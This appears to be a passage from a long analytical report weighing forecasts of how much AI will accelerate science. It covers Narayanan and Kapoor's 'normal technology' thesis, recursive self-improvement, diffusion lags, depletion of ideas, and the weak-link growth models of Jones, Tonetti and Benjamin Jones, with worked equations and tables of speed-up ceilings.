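Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that institutions adopt AI quickly. If they do, she thinks autonomous researchers have a 60% chance of arriving and would speed up science sixfold. If they are slow, she puts the chance at 10% and the speed-up at 1.5-fold. Her overall chance of arrival is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 20%. Fast adoption accounts for 12 of those 20 percentage points, so if autonomous researchers arrived, she should raise her probability of fast adoption from 20% to 60%. Her expected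 speed-up given arrival is then 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 1.5, or 4.2, which means 42 years of progress in the decade. If she instead estimated the speed-up separately from the chance of arrival, she would weight the two cases by their present odds and get 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 1.5, or 2.4, which means 24 years of progress.

The connection between customer use and AI improvement is weaker in some fields. A computer can check millions of attempted proofs without any customers, so AI can learn mathematics much as AlphaZero learned chess. AI companies also use their own agents for research, so they can use and correct them entirely in-house.

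theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, proposes buying the missing experience by paying people to record themselves at work and training AI on the recordings. This should work for skills that a recording captures, such as preparing samples or processing a claim. It would do less for decisions whose results take years to appear, such as which drug to take into human trials. theahura thinks the whole dispute comes down to whether AI can eventually do everything people can, and has yet to hear a reason why it couldn't. But Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that it will and still expect the process to take decades.

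### Self-improving AI and the limits outside it

Many forecasters who expect fast progress think recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, will shorten those decades. The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, was surprised that the essay barely mentioned it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their guide that self-improvement won't lead to superintelligence, because better technical design can't remove the external bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI.

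In his keynote, Narayanan takes the possibility more seriously and considers what would follow if a company achieved self-improvement within a year. He distinguishes self-improvement from humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence, and argues that none of the four implies any other. Self-improvement might mean only that a model suggests many small changes to its own design and keeps the ones that test well. He thinks existing models already have the potential to transform the economy, but that removing barriers such as unreliability and outdated regulation will take a couple of decades. A superintelligence trying to cure diseases would still need clinical trials, which often involve thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years.

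Amodei accepts most of these limits but still estimates a tenfold speed-up, because many trials can run in parallel. External bottlenecks are therefore a strong argument against superintelligence remaking medicine in weeks, but a much weaker one against a century of progress in a decade. The remaining dispute is over how quickly AI could find ways around the bottlenecks, which neither side has modelled.

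In a footnote to the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. By July 2026 Narayanan had made this exception part of the thesis, saying that the framework holds unless and until something like self-improvement breaks with the past. The exception is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument, because if better design could not remove the bottlenecks, self-improvement would make no difference to them. It makes more sense if some bottlenecks are easier to relieve than others. A much better AI couldn't make a patient's tumour respond sooner, but it might design a trial that needs fewer patients or choose drugs that fail less often.

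The case for gradual change depends partly on how far AI can surpass people. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting elections or persuading others to act against their own interests. Alexander replies that people evolved on the savannah with no need to forecast well, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that human ability comes more from learning and tools than from biology, and that AI is one of those tools. But if AI is compared with people who use AI, it could transform research without ever outperforming them.

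*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 response that overlaps heavily with Alexander's, argues that the essay has significant flaws and is popular mainly because people want it to be true. Its writer shares that wish, but thinks AI may be so different from normal technology that governance and alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) need urgent work.

### Do electric motors and computers predict AI?

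The forecast that change will take decades rests heavily on history. According to the economist Paul David, whose work the essay cites, electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station in 1882. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned the whole factory around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers. Computers followed a similar course. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth picked up only in the mid-1990s. *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* uses this productivity paradox to argue against Amodei and Hassabis.

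The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whom the guide credits as an influence, makes a related argument that a country gains economic leadership by spreading a general-purpose technology through many industries, even if it didn't invent the technology. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain largely because it trained many ordinary mechanical engineers who could put new machinery to work across the economy. If the same holds for research, the number of scientists who can use AI well would matter more than the quality of the best model. The analogy is imperfect because a cure found by one laboratory can be used everywhere, while one excellent factory does little for a national economy.

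Only some causes of the earlier lags apply to AI. Factory owners were slow to scrap buildings and steam engines that still worked, and early personal computers were expensive. AI reaches people through devices they already own, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that this has probably made diffusion slightly faster. Generative AI reached 40% of American adults within two years of its first mass-market product, compared with 20% within three years for personal computers, though they doubt the comparison because it ignores price and hours of use. Organisations still have to reorganise to use AI well. A laboratory whose AI proposes a hundred good experiments a week needs more technicians, more instruments and a new way of choosing between proposals. But unlike electric motors, AI can help people adopt it, by writing the software that connects it to older systems and teaching them how to use it,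 which supports the faster forecasts.

Diffusion doesn't slow everyone equally. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, asks whether AI is a normal technology. In their reply, Kapoor and Narayanan report that he accepts their case for slow effects on jobs but not their relative calm about AI's dangers. They answer that these are separate arguments, since an attacker can do harm without waiting for an organisation to adopt anything. Some scientists don't have to wait either. A mathematician with a subscription needs nobody's approval, and a small AI company can reorganise its work in weeks. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* similarly distinguishes faster model improvement from effects that depend on deployment.

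### "Could AI slow science?"

Narayanan and Kapoor worry that scientists are adopting AI too fast. Businesses that sell shoddy AI products lose customers, which makes them careful. Scientists have less reason for caution, because journals and universities reward publishing and are slow to catch errors. Their *Could AI slow science?* (July 2025) describes a "production-progress paradox", in which the number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but by the available measures progress stayed constant or slowed.

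Narayanan and Kapoor draw on several kinds of evidence about whether scientific progress is slowing. When Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries, the scientists rated those of the 1980s about as important as those of the 1910s, despite the enormous growth of science in between. Matt Clancy found that 90% of the work honoured in 1970 had appeared in the previous 20 years, compared with only 50% of the work honoured in 2015. That could mean that there are fewer great discoveries, or just that recognition takes longer. All the measures have flaws, and one that uses citations to identify disruptive papers doesn't classify AlphaFold as disruptive. Narayanan and Kapoor are confident that progress has fallen relative to the money and researchers devoted to science, a decline economists have also measured, but they are less sure that total progress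 has slowed.

How much AI can help depends partly on why scientific progress has slowed. If the easy discoveries have run out, extra effort from AI should help. Narayanan and Kapoor think this explains part of the slowdown at best, because science keeps opening new fields with easy discoveries of their own. They put more weight on the overproduction of papers. Scientists can read only so many, so as the number grows they fall back on the ones everybody cites, unusual work goes unnoticed, and authors learn not to risk it. Johan Chu and James Evans analysed over a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas had more trouble breaking through in subjects with more papers. Larger subjects may also be more mature, with fewer surprises left, so this doesn't prove that volume is to blame. If it is, using AI to write more papers would do little to speed up science, because the limit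 is how much scientists can read.

AI could also make research less reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor report that machine learning had already led to errors in more than 600 papers across 30 fields, and that reviewers seldom look at a paper's code. They accept that AI could help find such errors. They also worry that accurate predictions will lead scientists to keep bad theories. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe kept their model accurate by adding small circles to the planets' paths, so they had little reason to abandon it. In a recent experiment, an AI model trained on 10 million orbits predicted planetary motion very well without learning the law of gravity.

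Narayanan and Kapoor's last concern is that AI could reduce human understanding of many fields at once. This happened in one field when the mathematician William Thurston proved so many of the main theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, that graduate students stopped studying it. Interesting questions remained, but his proofs were hard to follow and there was less credit left to win, and within years few people understood the subject.

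A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that all this concerns AI "very much like the LLMs of July 2025", while Amodei is forecasting something very different. The objection is strong against the argument from errors, which mostly concerns people using weak tools carelessly. It also weakens the argument about attention, since an autonomous system could read every paper and act on what it found without a human reader. The paradox therefore applies most strongly to AI that helps people write papers, and should weaken as AI takes over more of the research. But Narayanan pointed out in September 2026 that ideas become more alike when everyone uses the same or similar models. That is also a problem for the millions of AI copies Amodei forecasts, which would probably share the same blind spots.

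Later reports are consistent with this account, at least for current tools. *AI in scientific publishing* (2026) finds that human checking of AI-generated papers is making publishing slower and more expensive. *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* describes research linking AI use to better careers for scientists and a narrower range of research questions.

### Automated research and mathematics in 2026

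Narayanan's September note responded to an Anthropic chart showing how much of the company's own work AI had automated. He expects the line for the chart's fourth level of automation, the second highest, to approach 100% without any sudden break. He cites software as a precedent, since many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but release products only moderately faster, with unclear benefits for users. He predicts that AI will take over anything people can specify as a task, leaving them the hard-to-define work between those tasks. METR has since estimated that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate. That is more than a moderate gain, so the software precedent may have led him to expect too little, but it is still compatible with his forecast of no sudden break.

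Narayanan's group is also testing whether agents can do open-ended AI research. It gives them a few thousand dollars and a problem whose solution human researchers have found but not yet published, so the agents can't look up the answer and those researchers can judge the results. By September the agents had shown weaknesses in creativity and judgment. He gives these weaknesses little weight in his forecast because he thinks AI may soon overcome them.

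In mathematics, one of his doubts is already out of date. In July he said that language models seemed nowhere close to the moments of insight that connect unrelated ideas, except possibly in narrow domains such as the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and he offered his explanations for this as hypotheses. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines of computer code, which independent mathematicians confirmed with several proof-checking programs.

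Narayanan had said that AI does better when its output can be verified, and a formal proof is about as verifiable as any work can be. But the result counts against the essay's suggestion that easily measured tasks tend to be less important, because a computer could check the solution to the best-known open problem in mathematics.

The argument about understanding has held up better. In *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard says of the proof that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Terence Tao, another mathematician quoted there, wants the field to give less credit for being first to prove something and more for explaining it. De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof must give people insight to count as one. On that definition, mathematics can advance only as fast as people can understand it,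 however capable AI becomes. Narayanan and Kapoor regard mathematics as an extreme case, because in fields such as weather forecasting or materials science a result can be useful even if nobody understands it. Human understanding therefore limits progress most in one of the fields where AI needs the least human help.

Narayanan wants to keep some of the human bottleneck. In the September note he argues that people needn't supervise every task but should keep enough points of oversight to remain in control, and that regulators should focus on closed loops in which AI improves itself without human involvement. The speed of research then depends partly on what people choose to permit. The 2025 essay warned that when a person must approve every action, the approval may become a formality, or competitors with less safe systems may win.

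## The economists' case: harder ideas and weak links

Narayanan and Kapoor think that the depletion of ideas explains at most part of science's slowdown. Many growth economists think depletion is a much bigger problem, and that each step forward takes more research than the last. Economists also argue that weak links, the tasks machines still do badly, hold back everything else. AI affects these two problems differently, though people often treat them as one. More researchers can make up for depletion, which lowers what each researcher achieves, but they help much less with weak links, which lower what each extra researcher adds.

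### Keeping up the same rate of progress

The standard evidence for depletion is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by Nicholas Bloom, Charles (Chad) Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They calculated research productivity by dividing the growth rate of some measure of progress by the number of effective researchers. To account for equipment and differences in skill, which a headcount would ignore, they calculated the number of effective researchers by dividing research spending by the earnings of highly educated workers. If such a worker earns $100,000 a year, a company that spends $20 million a year on research has 200 effective researchers.

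The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled roughly every two years since the early 1970s. By the 2010s, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had at the start, and research productivity had fallen by 6.8% a year. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year for corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, measured by crop yields, and at a similar rate for cancer and heart disease, measured by years of life saved. Drug companies raised their research effort about ninefold between 1970 and 2014, while new drugs per effective researcher fell about fivefold. Across the American economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s without any lasting increase in growth, and research productivity has fallen by 5.1% a year, halving about every 13 years.

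Some of this decline comes from measuring progress in percentages. If the same number of corn breeders added two bushels an acre every year, their percentage gains would shrink though they were adding the same amount of grain. For chips, an absolute measure would show researchers becoming far more productive, since each doubling adds more transistors than all the earlier ones together. But the number of crop researchers grew so much that depletion would show up in crops on either measure. Percentages also suit this debate, because a forecast of "50 years of progress" means 50 years at the usual rate of growth.

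### If researchers can be copied

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Electricity, antibiotics, computers and the internet all arrived in that time, and none changed the rate. In slides for a May 2026 talk, Charles Jones suggests that such inventions may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI may be the latest of them. He calls this view pessimistic but possible. If it is right, AI could matter as much as electricity without visibly changing the growth rate.

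Depletion alone doesn't support that conclusion if AI can do research unaided, because the supply of researchers could then grow far faster than it ever has. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates that effective computing power grows about tenfold a year. This is the rounded-down product of three annual changes: chips deliver about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, investment in them grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective computing power by ten billion, so for every AI instance that companies can run today, they could then run more instances than there are people.

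To compare this with depletion, suppose AI multiplies research effort by M from the first day of a decade, while human effort keeps growing just fast enough to sustain the usual rate of progress. If research productivity halves with every 13 years' worth of progress, the progress P made in ten years, measured in ordinary years, satisfies

2^(P/13) = 1 + M × (2^(10/13) − 1).

With M = 1, P is 10. If M is 10, P is only about 39, because researchers work through the easier ideas sooner and each later one takes more effort. A full century of progress requires M to be about 290. The number of human scientists could not grow that much, but 290 is tiny next to a factor of ten billion.

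So depletion matters a great deal if AI needs supervision and rather little if it doesn't. If every project still needed a scientist for a tenth of the work, total research effort could rise at most tenfold, and the decade would bring at most 39 years of progress. If AI could do whole projects alone, computing power would be the limit, and even a small fraction of the growth Genewein and colleagues project would outpace depletion.

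The ten billion figure counts copies of today's AI, however, and a copy that can't do research adds nothing to research effort. Genewein and colleagues note that more advanced systems may each need much more computing power, and that companies may use much of the new supply for training and simulation rather than running more copies. They also expect any tasks that still need people to become bottlenecks. Part of their growth rate comes from better chips, the field in which research productivity fell 18-fold. Chips have kept improving because companies kept adding researchers, so that trend will continue only if companies keep adding them or AI takes over the work.

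Bloom and his co-authors' method would also detect a change of this kind. They measure research effort by spending rather than headcount, so a thousand AI researchers that cost as much as ten people would count as ten researchers. Research productivity would then appear to rise after decades of decline. A sustained rise in research productivity in chips or drug discovery would be good evidence that AI was adding researchers faster than ideas were getting harder to find.

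### The burden of knowledge

The economist Benjamin Jones offers a different reason why research takes more people, in *The Burden of Knowledge and the Death of the Renaissance Man* (2009). Even if good ideas are as plentiful as ever, a new researcher has to learn more before reaching the frontier. She can study for longer, which shortens her working life, or learn a narrower field, which makes her depend on others. In American patent records, Jones found that inventors were getting their first patent later in life, working in larger teams and switching fields less often.

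This burden would hardly slow autonomous AI. A company has to train a model only once, and every copy then has the same knowledge, whereas each human generation has to learn from scratch.

AI could also relieve the burden without being autonomous. A cell biologist who needs an unfamiliar statistical method can ask a model to explain and apply it, instead of taking a course or recruiting a statistician. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks AI plausibly makes it easier to retrieve and combine earlier work, though he has only anecdotes so far. In a growth model, that effect would make depletion itself less severe.

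The gain from shorter training is probably modest. If a scientist starts independent work at 32 and retires at 67, saving three years of training would lengthen her career by 9%, from 35 years to 38. A larger gain would have to come from one person combining fields that now take a team. But she needs some knowledge of a field to ask a sensible question in it and recognise a wrong answer. The machine-learning errors that worry Narayanan and Kapoor show what can happen when scientists borrow a method they haven't mastered. The more reliable the AI's answers are, the less of this knowledge she needs, so better AI could ease the burden of knowledge considerably while people still directed all the research.

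### What weak links do to growth

The weak-links argument goes back to the economist Michael Kremer's "O-ring" theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In this theory, the worst-performed step in a process can determine the value of the whole. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies the idea to the whole American economy.

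The argument resembles Amdahl's law but allows for some substitution. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which shows how easily more of one task makes up for a shortage of another. Suppose machines perform a set of tasks without limit and at no cost, and that these tasks now account for a share s of the economy. If nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

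When σ is 1 or more, unlimited output of any task makes total output unlimited. Jones and Tonetti assume a σ of 0.3, which makes the gains small. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by less than 1%. Work that people could do remotely on a computer accounts for about a third of GDP. Automating all of it perfectly would raise GDP by 19%, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). If σ were 0.5, the gain would be 50%.

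Jones and Tonetti defend a low σ with evidence from computing. The share of American business income going to computers fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even as computing became cheap and computing power grew enormously. If cheap computing could easily have replaced other things, that share would have risen.

The 19% also assumes that the displaced office workers do no other work. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the same equations would give a gain of about 78%. Few accountants could quickly become electricians, so the true gain over a few years would fall between the two figures.

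### From one step to a century of automation

These calculations cover the automation of only one block of tasks. Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy that automates gradually, with firms giving each task to machines once machines do it more cheaply than people. In American business since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Each year, firms have given machines about 1.7% of the tasks people still did. Machines did 81% of tasks by 2023, up from 33% in 1950.

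Most of the growth came from automating more tasks rather than from improving machines at tasks they already did. Jones and Tonetti estimate that at least 87% of productivity growth after 1950 would have disappeared if firms had automated nothing new. Machines would have become very good at a third of the work, but the rest would have limited output.

In the simulation, output funds research, research produces ideas, and ideas improve the machines, which then take over more tasks and raise output again. The tasks that people still do slow this cycle. Their number falls by 1.7% a year, so halving it takes about 41 years, and they limit the whole economy until they are nearly gone. Jones and Tonetti run the model twice, once with machines improving as they have across American business and once with all machines improving as fast as those in the computer industry.

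| | Past patterns continue | Every industry automates like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' improvement over people's | 3.6 points a year faster | 9.5 points a year faster |
| Human tasks automated each year at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Growth in income per person | 2.5% by 2075 | Nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

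The numbers in the left-hand column have changed with each draft. In January 2026 Jones and Tonetti put income 4% above trend after 20 years and 19% above it after 40, the figures Agrawal and colleagues quote. The March version, which the table follows, lowered the 40-year figure to 13%, and Charles Jones's May slides show 15% at what appears to be the same date. The gain arrives slowly in every version. In the right-hand column, the slides show faster growth than the March version, with the rate reaching 13%.

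Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, summarises a talk by Jones and Tonetti as predicting explosive growth after a delay of 75 years. That is the slow case, in which it makes almost no difference for 75 years whether machines will eventually do every task or leave 3% to people forever. A forecaster who accepts the historical pace of automation can therefore ignore full autonomy for most of this century. In the fast case, full autonomy determines whether income explodes before 2060 or growth eventually falls back to the slow rate at which people improve.

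The fast case is also fairly close to compressed progress. If growth rises from about 6% in 2030 to nearly 10% in 2040, the 2030s would contain almost 40 years of ordinary income growth. So weak links don't rule out a fast forecast. Jones and Tonetti describe their two cases as extremes and say reality is likely to fall between them. But the fast case starts with growth of 4.2%, about twice the normal American rate, so the economy is not on that path yet.

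### How much depends on the pace of automation

Depletion and weak links meet in a single number in this model, which Jones and Tonetti call Φ. It measures the strength of the flywheel. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes, and if it is below 1, growth eventually settles at a steady rate. Depletion lowers Φ by making ideas cost more, and they set its strength at about the level that Bloom and his co-authors estimated. Faster automation raises Φ. Their approximation is

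Φ ≈ (0.5% + 1.43 × x) / 3%,

where x is the share of remaining human tasks that firms automate each year, 0.5% is the rate at which people improve, and 3% is the initial growth of total output. The factor 1.43 is 1/(1 − σ). With x at 1.7%, Φ is almost exactly 1, and at 4% it is about 2.

The dividing line is an x of 1.75%, close to the historical rate. A small error in measuring x could therefore completely change the model's forecast for the distant future, but not for the next few decades, because an economy near the line accelerates very slowly in either case. x is also the least certain number in the paper. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated each one by a given date. They call this measurement heroic. If the true rate were half as high, the estimated lead of machines over people in American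 business would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

The history of x also can't show how quickly AI will automate tasks. A forecaster who expects autonomous AI within a few years is predicting a sharp jump in x, and data ending in 2023 are little evidence against that.

### Growth in GDP is not growth in science

Jones and Tonetti simulate income, and their model treats science only as something the economy buys. In the model, a research laboratory uses the same mix of tasks as a car factory or a hospital, so AI cannot transform research much sooner than it transforms everything else.

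In the most extreme scenario that Korinek, Jones and colleagues model in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, GDP is 32% higher than it would have been without AI, and the economy is growing by 15% a year. Yet the stock of ideas is only 0.6% higher, about four months of ordinary progress. They assume that AI doesn't change the share of GDP spent on research, so a 32% bigger economy does 32% more research. Estimates by Bloom and his co-authors imply that this raises the stock of ideas by only about 10% in the long run, and most of that comes after 2030.

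That is almost the reverse of Amodei's forecast, although the Anthropic Institute published the paper and Amodei runs Anthropic. He expects AI to transform biology first and most other things later. In the economists' model, AI transforms the economy by 2030 but scientific progress barely speeds up. They say they left out some of the feedback between research and automation, and that their estimate for innovation is probably a lower bound. The estimate is better read as what happens if AI only makes research budgets bigger, and it is of very little use for predicting what happens if AI does the research.

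### What the critics would change

Coey complains that nothing in the Jones–Tonetti model is specific to AI, and that an economist could have written it ten years ago. In the model, a new idea raises productivity on every task. Coey argues that in practice, companies have strong reasons to aim their inventions at the tasks that hold them back. That is fair, but companies had the same reasons throughout the twentieth century, so the historical rate of automation already reflects much of their effort. The objection works only if AI is better at easing bottlenecks than earlier technology was.

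He also points out that the model has only one kind of idea, so it can't represent AI research that improves AI, and that it has no digital workers whose numbers could grow with investment. These omissions matter more, because autonomous AI researchers would be digital workers producing better digital workers. Coey admits that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them.

A blogger at Bayesian Investor who had heard Jones speak expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, far above the 13% in Jones's fast case. The blogger keeps the model but changes one input, arguing that if general-purpose robots can match typical workers by about 2030, weak links will mostly stop being human and it will no longer matter how hard human tasks are to substitute. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some work for at least several decades, such as comforting a patient with dementia through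 a confused night, rewiring an old building or teaching kindergarten. The blogger thinks that by about 2030 AI will outdo people at whichever of these tasks economic growth requires.

This disagreement is almost entirely about when AI will be able to do various tasks, especially physical ones. The blogger says that Jones's model should produce the blogger's growth forecast under these assumptions. The case for early robots rests partly on METR's time horizons, which measure work on a computer, and on the claim that the trend carries over to physical tasks. This claim is the weakest step, because robots, like self-driving cars, learn slowly from practice in the real world. Coey, by contrast, would expect the economy to respond faster than Jones does even if they agreed about which tasks AI can do.

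Charles Jones thinks AI could be dangerous even if growth is slow. A chain with one damaged link can fail at once, so someone who misuses AI to attack the financial system could do great harm long before AI has made most people much richer.

### Is human judgment a lasting weak link?

Agrawal and colleagues apply the same concern to science and think judgment will be the hardest part for AI. By judgment they mean the ability to see the significance of a fact or possibility, both in practice and in light of human values. It includes sensitivity to context, weighing conflicting aims, guessing at causes and drawing analogies. Scientists need it to choose questions as well as to interpret results.

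They divide research into four stages (generating questions, generating ideas, generating designs, and testing) and multiply the productivity of each to get the total. Taken literally, this equation implies larger gains from AI than the weak-links formula does. If AI made design ten times as productive and changed nothing else, total productivity would also rise tenfold, whereas in Jones and Tonetti's model the unchanged stages would prevent most of that gain. Their cautious forecast therefore depends more on their assumptions about what AI can do than on this equation. They would call even a doubling of long-run growth, from 2% to 4%, transformational.

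They assume, rather than show, that AI will struggle with judgment for ten years, and they don't rule out that AI will eventually acquire it. In this report's terms, they assume a limit on the share of research tasks that AI can do, however long the tasks it can complete. A different assumption about judgment gives a different forecast from the same model.

Several results from 2026 count against the assumption. Genewein and colleagues list an AI-generated proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time, and a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers. Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis is further evidence. Finding such proofs takes some of what Agrawal and colleagues call judgment, such as sensing which approach is promising and seeing that one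 problem resembles another.

But the mathematicians' problems were already famous, so AI did not need judgment to know they were worth solving. Agrawal and colleagues also expect judgment to matter most where data are scarce. A proof checker can test as many attempts as an AI makes, which is close to having unlimited data. AI has done worse at deciding what is worth doing, as METR found when it asked models to design evaluations.

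Biomedicine is a harder test. Genewein and colleagues also mention a system in which many AI agents propose new uses for existing drugs and compete to have their hypotheses selected. Ranking hypotheses is part of a scientist's judgment, but only experiments can show whether the ranking was good.

Ten years therefore looks too long for fields where a computer can check the answer. There is little evidence for other fields, partly because good judgment takes so long to recognise. A biologist may wait a decade to learn whether she chose the right question, and it would take just as long to show that an AI had chosen a better one.

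## How much autonomy buys when research tasks depend on one another

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) gives an equation for how much faster science would go if, for example, AI took over half of what scientists do, did it superbly, and left the other half unchanged. Both camps can put their own numbers into it. Jones, who is known for his work on the burden of knowledge and is not the Charles Jones who worked with Tonetti, takes up Amodei's question about the "marginal returns to intelligence".

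### Three quantities

One of the three is the share of research tasks that machines do, where "machines" includes microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators as well as AI. Another is how productive machines are at those tasks relative to their cost. The third is the strength of bottlenecks, θ (theta), which measures how much poor performance on one task reduces overall performance.

If one of two equally important tasks in a project becomes infinitely productive while the other stays the same, the effect on total output depends on θ. Output grows without limit if θ is 0 or more, quadruples if θ is −1/2, doubles if θ is −1, and rises by only 26% if θ is −3. θ equals 1 − 1/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution, so the σ of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume for the whole economy corresponds to a θ of about −2.3.

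Jones writes the idea production function as

rate of progress = ζ × Z^φ × [average of r(j)^θ over all tasks j]^(1/θ).

Z is whatever researchers want to improve, such as survival after a heart attack. r(j) is the amount of work they get done on task j, φ determines whether progress gets easier or harder as Z rises, and ζ is a constant. A laboratory with a fixed budget spreads its money over the tasks to make progress as fast as possible, and gives a task to a machine only where that is cheaper than paying a person. He then works out how much faster progress becomes when machines improve and take over more tasks:

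speed-up = [λ^(−b) × s × (1 − ρ(1 − γ))/γ + ρ × (1 − s)]^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1).

Here γ is the share of tasks machines do now, and s is their share of research spending. λ is the factor by which machines become more productive, and ρ is the fraction of today's human tasks that people continue to do. Greater autonomy, in the sense of machines doing a larger share of tasks, lowers ρ. Greater intelligence, greater speed and lower cost all raise λ.

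The first term in the brackets is the drag from machines' tasks, and the second is the drag from people's. Raising λ reduces only the first, so as machine productivity grows without limit, the speed-up approaches [ρ(1 − s)]^(−1/b), which is finite as long as people have any tasks left to do.

### A laboratory with $900,000

Jones mostly assumes that θ = −1, that machines already do half of research tasks, and that a third of research spending goes to machines. The spending share is based on official statistics, which put labour at about two-thirds of the total.

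If AI takes over a quarter of the human tasks and all machines become infinitely productive, the laboratory no longer needs the $300,000 it spent on machines or $150,000 of its pay. The remaining tasks used to cost $450,000, half the budget. The laboratory can now spend the whole budget on them, so it gets twice as much of each done. Progress is also no longer held up by the other half of the work, which doubles it again. The speed-up is 2 × 2, or 4, and better AI can't raise it further unless it takes over more tasks.

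If AI takes over half of the human tasks, humans are left with tasks that used to cost $300,000, a third of the budget, so the ceiling is 3 × 3, or 9. If it takes over 90%, the remaining tasks used to cost $60,000, a fifteenth of the budget, so the ceiling is 15 × 15, or 225.

These are ceilings, and the highest one is the hardest to approach. With 90% of human tasks automated, the ceiling is 225, but the formula gives a speed-up of 59 if machines are 100 times as productive as now, and 14 if they are ten times as productive. With half of the tasks automated, a hundredfold improvement already gives 6.8 out of a possible 9, so a superintelligence could add little more. Chollet's doubts about whether intelligence can keep rising therefore hardly affect the forecast at that level of automation.

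Jones defines transformative AI as AI that makes progress ten times as fast, the same figure Amodei uses. At θ = −1, no amount of intelligence can achieve this until AI takes over slightly more than half of human research tasks. If AI took over 60%, machines would have to be about 100 times as productive as today's. At 80% they would have to be about ten times as productive, and at 100%, 4.4 times. Full automation by machines no better than today's would raise the rate of progress only 2.25-fold. Broader automation and more capable machines each have fairly little effect alone.

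These results are sensitive to θ. At θ = −1/2, where a laboratory can more easily make up for a scarce task by doing more of the others, the exponent is 3 instead of 2. Automating half of the human tasks then allows a 27-fold speed-up (3 × 3 × 3), and automating 30% is enough for a tenfold speed-up.

### When the equipment does not improve

The ceilings of 4, 9 and 225 depend on the assumption that λ applies to every machine in the laboratory. As λ goes to infinity, the microscopes, the chemicals and the building become infinitely productive along with the AI, but superintelligent software would not have that effect on physical equipment.

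Jones is aware of this and works out one case. If people keep all their present tasks and AI accounts for half of what machines do, making that half infinitely productive speeds up progress by 44%, compared with 125% if all the machines became infinitely productive. He adds that the larger multiples would also be harder to reach, but doesn't calculate by how much.

We can calculate the maximum speed-up from his equations. Let u be the share of today's research spending that goes on tasks AI can't improve, whether people or equipment do them. If everything else becomes free and unlimited, progress speeds up by a factor of 1/u^(1/b), which is 1/u² at θ = −1. Suppose AI takes over every human task. If AI can't improve the tasks that take half of the spending on equipment and materials, u is one sixth and the ceiling is 36. If it can't improve any of the tasks that spending goes on, u is one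 third and the ceiling is 9, so even infinitely capable AI doing all the human work could leave progress less than ten times as fast as today.

| Human tasks AI takes over | All equipment improves without limit | Half of it does | None of it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 25% | 4 | 2.25 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 9 | 4 | 2.25 |
| 90% | 225 | 18 | 6 |
| 100% | No limit | 36 | 9 |

The table gives the ceiling on the speed-up at θ = −1. In the left-hand column, each further step of automation raises the ceiling by more than the one before, and automating the last tenth of human tasks raises it by more than all the earlier steps combined. In the right-hand column, automating the last tenth raises the ceiling from 6 to 9.

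It isn't obvious which column describes a real laboratory. AI could make equipment such as microscopes more productive by choosing better experiments, and Amodei expects it to invent better instruments too. But a chemical costs the same whether a person or an AI orders it.

### Evidence on the strength of bottlenecks

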